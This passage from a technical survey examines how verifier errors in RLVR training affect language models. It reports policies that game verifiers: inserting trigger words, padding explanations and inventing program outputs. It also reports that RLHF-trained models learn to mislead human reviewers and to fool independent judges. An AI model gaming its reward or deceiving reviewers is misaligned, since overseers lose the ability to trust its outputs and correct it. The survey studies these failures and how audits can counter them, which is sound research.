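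A verifier's error rate can also rise simply because the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, stronger models made errors that were harder to detect, and the false-positive rate rose from 32 percent on weak models' answers to 83 percent on strong models' answers. The experiment compared different models rather than following one model through training, but it supports the survey's advice to measure both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

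### Random errors

The simplest model of verifier error assumes that the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the output is correct. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that each of the two error rates must then be constant across tasks and outputs, and the verifier's mistakes must be independent of how the policy samples its outputs. Under these assumptions, a policy can't learn to trigger the verifier's errors.

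For such errors the learning signal scales with J, which is one minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that after group normalization the average difference in weight between correct and incorrect outputs is J / s, where s is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose half the outputs are correct, the false-positive rate is 20 percent and the false-negative rate is 10 percent. Then J is 0.7 and s is about 0.50. The difference in weight is 1.41, compared with 2 for a perfect verifier, so the policy learns in the right direction but more slowly.

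Rad and colleagues then derive an equation for p, the share of outputs that are incorrect:

dp/dt = −η (J / s) p² (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. If J is positive, p falls towards zero, however small J is. If J is zero, p stays constant, and if J is negative, p rises towards one. p also stays constant if it is exactly one, because a policy that never produces a correct output leaves training no correct outputs to reinforce.

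Gupta and Joshi's experiments on code generation confirmed that learning reverses when J changes sign. J predicted the final scores less well. Models trained at J = 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, while models trained with a clean verifier scored 20.8. They also cite a study in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent of verdicts were flipped, even though J was still 0.4. So under random errors, J predicts the direction of learning fairly well but is a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost.

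If the error rates are known, a developer can correct for them. One of Cai and colleagues' methods replaces each reward r with

(r − false-positive rate) / J.

In the example above, an accepted output would get 1.14 and a rejected one −0.29, so rewards would average 1 for correct outputs and 0 for incorrect ones. The corrected rewards have to bypass group normalization, which would cancel the correction. The correction also assumes that errors are random, so it offers little protection once the policy learns to trigger a particular verifier error.

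### Delay, plateau and collapse

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tests what happens when the verifier's errors depend on the output. The team trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They could calculate every answer exactly, so they could deliberately add errors to the verifier and still measure true accuracy. The table shows accuracy on 500 new sums after training. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B scored 20.6 percent and OLMo3-7B scored 16.2 percent.

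| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
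| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The drop from 85.6 to 0.6 percent is the difference between two trained models, but the model rewarded for "python" also ended up far worse than it was before training. J can't explain this decline. The verifier accepted every correct answer, so its false-negative rate was zero and J could not fall below zero. In that case, the theory of random errors predicts slow learning or, at worst, no learning.

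The two words had different effects because the policy learned a different way of answering with each. It put "Certainly" in front of mostly sound working, but with "python" it wrote something like a program and then made up the program's output. For the sum above, one such response gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

False negatives did much less harm, even when they were extreme. In one test the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first it rejected almost everything. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at the sums. But a policy can't avoid every false negative this way. It learns nothing from a subject in which the verifier rejects all answers.

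### Conditions for exploitation

A policy can exploit an error only if it sometimes produces the trigger. When the team started from a model already trained to follow instructions, the policy never wrote "python", and training went almost as well as with a clean verifier. The trigger must also be easy to learn and reliably rewarded. Errors tied to the length of a response were harder to exploit, and the false-positive rate in most of those runs stayed below 30 percent. When "python" triggered the error only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it.

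The damage also depends on how the trigger relates to correct work. The team measures this with a trigger's conditional advantage, the average weight that outputs containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier. A positive value means those outputs are better than average. The table shows results for four phrases.

| Phrase that earned a reward | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
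|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The phrase "Reason step by" came from the instructions, which the policy learned to repeat instead of answering. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but was less common, and it became rarer as the policy learned to solve the sums. "Add the first" was as uncommon as "Let me verify", but it became more common because it often appeared in correct solutions.

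The team chose phrases that appeared in 5 to 15 percent of outputs, so these results provide little evidence about a trigger that appears once in 10,000. They do show why a verifier with a lower error rate can be worse for training. In another test, the verifier first accepted answers within a set distance of the right one, on either side. The team then changed it to accept errors on only one side. This removed some false positives, but the final accuracy was lower, probably because the reward now pushed every answer in the same direction.

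Real errors may often be milder than these planted ones. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, false positives from incomplete unit tests did not become more common during training, even in a run twice as long.

### What the training record leaves out

A rising reward can mean that the policy is improving or that it is exploiting an error in the verifier. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a developer can't tell which from the training record alone, even if it includes every prompt, output, reward and gradient.

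The proof compares two possible cases with the same verifier, one where every output it accepts is correct and one where some are wrong. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, so it would run identically in both cases and leave the same record. Any alarm based only on that record would therefore go off equally often whether or not the verifier had accepted wrong outputs.

For the same reason, a developer who knows that some accepted outputs are wrong can't tell from the record which ones. No adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also making correct outputs less common, because the record would look the same if the correct and incorrect outputs swapped places. The adjustment would then do the opposite of what the developer intended.

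These results are for the worst case, in which any accepted output could be right or wrong. In practice, anyone can see that an empty answer to a mathematics problem is wrong, but that knowledge comes from outside the record. Certified test cases can supply it just as well as expert audits can, so the proof gives no reason to prefer either method.

Moya and colleagues then show how audits, which give the true labels of accepted outputs, can help. Their method calculates which change to the policy would make the audited errors less likely, removes any part of that change that would affect the overall acceptance rate, and adds the rest to the normal update. If the verifier has no false negatives, any probability that the errors lose goes to correct outputs. The guarantee holds only if the audits cover every accepted error the policy produces and the correction outweighs the reward for those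 errors. Partial audits can also work if the errors they miss respond to the same change.

The team tested this on a small language model that had to replace a series of digits. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the last two right and the rest wrong. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of outputs on new prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. The share of correct outputs was 97.2 percent with audits of every accepted output and 95.2 percent with audits of a quarter of them. The test favoured auditing, since there was one obvious kind of error and the audits were never wrong.

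A simpler simulation shows why one early audit isn't enough. When 10 percent of accepted outputs were wrong at the start, accuracy rose during training, and when half were wrong, it fell. At 30 percent, accuracy rose at first and then fell, so an early audit would have missed the decline.

### Predicting the type of failure

The results on exploitable errors suggest that error rates measured before training predict little about how it will go. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, had more success with other measurements. Their policy had to explain why an access rule allowed or blocked a request, citing only the features that determined the decision. There were 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a program to work out the right reasons for each one.

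Before training, the team tested flawed verifiers on constructed explanations whose true scores they knew. They call this an audit, and it is a test suite in the sense used here. They measured selection error, the chance that a verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations, and whether it scored explanations too high or too low on average. They then used a short pilot run to measure how often every output in a group got the same reward. The table gives the policy's true score after training, with two runs where available. Its true score before training was 0.73.

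| What the verifier did | Selection error | Final true score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored explanations exactly | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 | Improved |
| Confused some related features | 0.03 | 0.84, 0.81 | Little harm |
| Misread each feature 15 percent of the time | 0.14 | 0.68, 0.65 | Signal diluted by noise |
| Checked only that the cited features were enough to fix the decision | 0.21 | 0.67, 0.64 | Padded explanations |
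| Checked only the decision | 0.50 | 0.71 | Almost no signal |

Citing every feature is always enough to determine the decision, so the policy learned to pad its explanations. In one case it cited eight features when three mattered. The verifier that checked only the decision soon gave every output the maximum score, and the policy learned nothing from 137 of 150 updates.

These types of failure recurred when the team repeated the experiment with different software and models, but the size of the damage changed. Padding lowered the true score by 0.22 points in the original runs but by only 0.02 to 0.10 in the ten repeats. The team ruled out several explanations for the difference but did not find the cause. The method can therefore help a developer decide what to repair, but it cannot predict how much a failure will reduce accuracy. No model had more than about four billion parameters, so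 larger ones might behave differently.

Arunkumar and colleagues also advise developers to prefer a verifier that scores too low over one that scores too high, if they must choose. Their results support this only weakly. The verifier that misread features scored too low and led to a drop of about 0.21 points, almost as large as the drop from the one that encouraged padding. Verifiers that score too high look clearly worse only after the results are adjusted for selection error and the share of updates that carry any signal.

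The prediction also depended on good test cases. Without the padded explanations in the constructed set, the verifier that encouraged padding would probably have had a lower selection error.

### Where to spend a fixed number of audits

Once training has started, auditing every accepted output is usually too expensive. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies which outputs to check and what reward to assign when an audit catches an error. Its audits use a stronger automatic check, such as a full set of tests, but the same questions arise when experts do the auditing.

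If the verifier accepts k of the K outputs in a group, the GRPO formula gives each accepted output a weight of about

√((K − k) / k).

In a group of 16 outputs, an accepted output's normalized advantage is 3.9 if it is the only one accepted, 1.0 if eight are accepted, and 0.26 if 15 are accepted. An undetected false positive therefore has the most influence when few other outputs pass, so Li and colleagues audit the groups with the fewest acceptances first.

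Changing a caught error's reward from 1 to 0 may not teach the policy to avoid it. Suppose a group has four false positives and 12 rejected failures. After the change, all 16 rewards are zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. If the caught errors get −1 instead, their weights change from +1.73 to −1.73, and the policy learns to avoid them.

The team tested this on programming problems, starting from a model that exploited the verifier in about a quarter of its outputs. They audited a third of the accepted outputs in each update and penalized the errors they caught. When they started with the groups that had the fewest accepted outputs, exploitation almost disappeared within about ten updates in all three runs. When they audited groups in random order, it rose to between 36 and 52 percent, compared with 53 percent without audits. Starting with the groups that had the fewest acceptances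 also took about half as many audits, because there were fewer accepted outputs to check once exploitation declined. An audit budget of 10 percent was too small to stop the exploitation.

These audits overrepresent groups with few acceptances, so estimating the verifier's error rate still requires a separate random sample.

Experts could rarely work at this scale. One run in the study used 1,498 audits over 40 updates, which would take an expert about 250 hours at ten minutes per audit. Li and colleagues also assume that the stronger check is reliable, and warn that training would push the policy towards any blind spots in that check.

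### Suites before training and audits during it

A test suite can find an exploitable error before any policy does, as Ray's fuzzing did, and fixing it then prevents the policy from learning to exploit it. But the suite covers only triggers that someone imagined or a search found. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers searched for short pieces of text that fooled model judges, then retrained the judges to reject them. The retraining prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it, but a new search still found text that fooled the retrained judges 9 to 31 percent of the time.

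An audit of a later checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved partway through training) can reveal verifier errors the policy has found, including ones nobody anticipated, but it may reveal them late. An expert who judges 100 accepted outputs at each checkpoint will probably miss an error until it makes up about 1 percent of acceptances, and by then training may have rewarded it many times.

Infrequent audits can also miss the spread of an error. If the odds of an error grow by a factor of 1.1 with each update, its share of outputs rises from 5 to 95 percent in about 62 updates, so an audit every 100 updates could miss the whole rise. In practice, the speed varies widely. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, the false-positive rate of the verifier that accepted approximate answers neared 100 percent after about 50 updates. In a study of eight planted judge biases that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies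 took between 68 and 478 updates to exploit six of the biases and never exploited the other two.

Discovering the error late makes it harder to undo. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tested using a perfect verifier for some of the updates. Using it for one update in ten rescued most of the runs that would have stalled, but preventing a collapse required it for every second update. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. Developers should therefore keep earlier checkpoints so they can repair the verifier and restart from before the error spread.

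Comparing checkpoints could also help experts use their time more efficiently. A program can list the phrases, formats and methods that have become more common among accepted outputs since the last audit. The list can't show whether a change is good or bad, as Moya and colleagues' proof implies, but an expert can judge a few examples of each change.

### When training also misleads the reviewers

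Human audits can become less reliable during training, because a policy that learns to satisfy a verifier may also become better at convincing people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, giving reviewers three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Training didn't make the models better at the tasks, but it made reviewers more likely to accept wrong answers, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems. Some of the faulty programs passed the tests that reviewers wrote.

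The risk that RLVR trains a model to sway reviewers depends on the verifier. An answer checker that reads only a final number does not reward persuasive reasoning, so any effect on reviewers would be accidental. A model judge that reads the whole response can reward confident language or invented evidence, which may also sway reviewers.

Gupta and Joshi cite a more recent study of model judges, in which policies trained against judges that reason before grading learned to fool the separate "gold" judge as well. The policies' outputs won 89.6 percent of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. The study shows that an independent judge can share a weakness with the one used in training, though human experts may be harder to fool.

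This could hide a problem from an audit. Suppose that at an early checkpoint 20 of 100 accepted outputs are wrong and the expert notices 80 percent of them, or 16. At a later checkpoint 30 of 100 are wrong, but these errors are more convincing and the expert notices only half, or 15. The verifier would appear to have improved slightly, although the share of accepted outputs that are wrong had risen from 20 to 30 percent.

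One objection to Wen and colleagues' result is that their reviewers had only minutes, while an expert auditing a verifier can spend an hour on a difficult output. Extra time should help when the output itself contains evidence of an error, such as a step in a proof that doesn't follow, but it helps less when a claim can't be checked from the text.

Reviewers can fill some of that gap by running code and using tools. The model that invented a program's output could mislead someone who only read its response, but running the program or using a calculator would expose the mistake. Reviewers should therefore run these checks themselves instead of relying on results the policy reports. For programs, they also need tests from other people or automatically generated inputs, since Wen and colleagues' reviewers missed faults when they relied on their own tests.

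Using several reviewers also helps, as long as they don't tend to miss the same errors. If two reviewers each independently miss 30 percent of wrong outputs, only 9 percent will get past both.

Auditors can also measure how often reviewers accept the policy's wrong responses. They can give the latest checkpoint tasks whose answers are certain, then mix its wrong responses into the audit without telling the reviewers. The share that reviewers accept is an estimate of their false-positive rate on that policy's outputs. If this rate rises from one checkpoint to the next, a drop in reported errors is no longer reliable evidence that the verifier is making fewer of them. The estimate applies best to tasks similar to those with certain answers, which are often the easiest to check.
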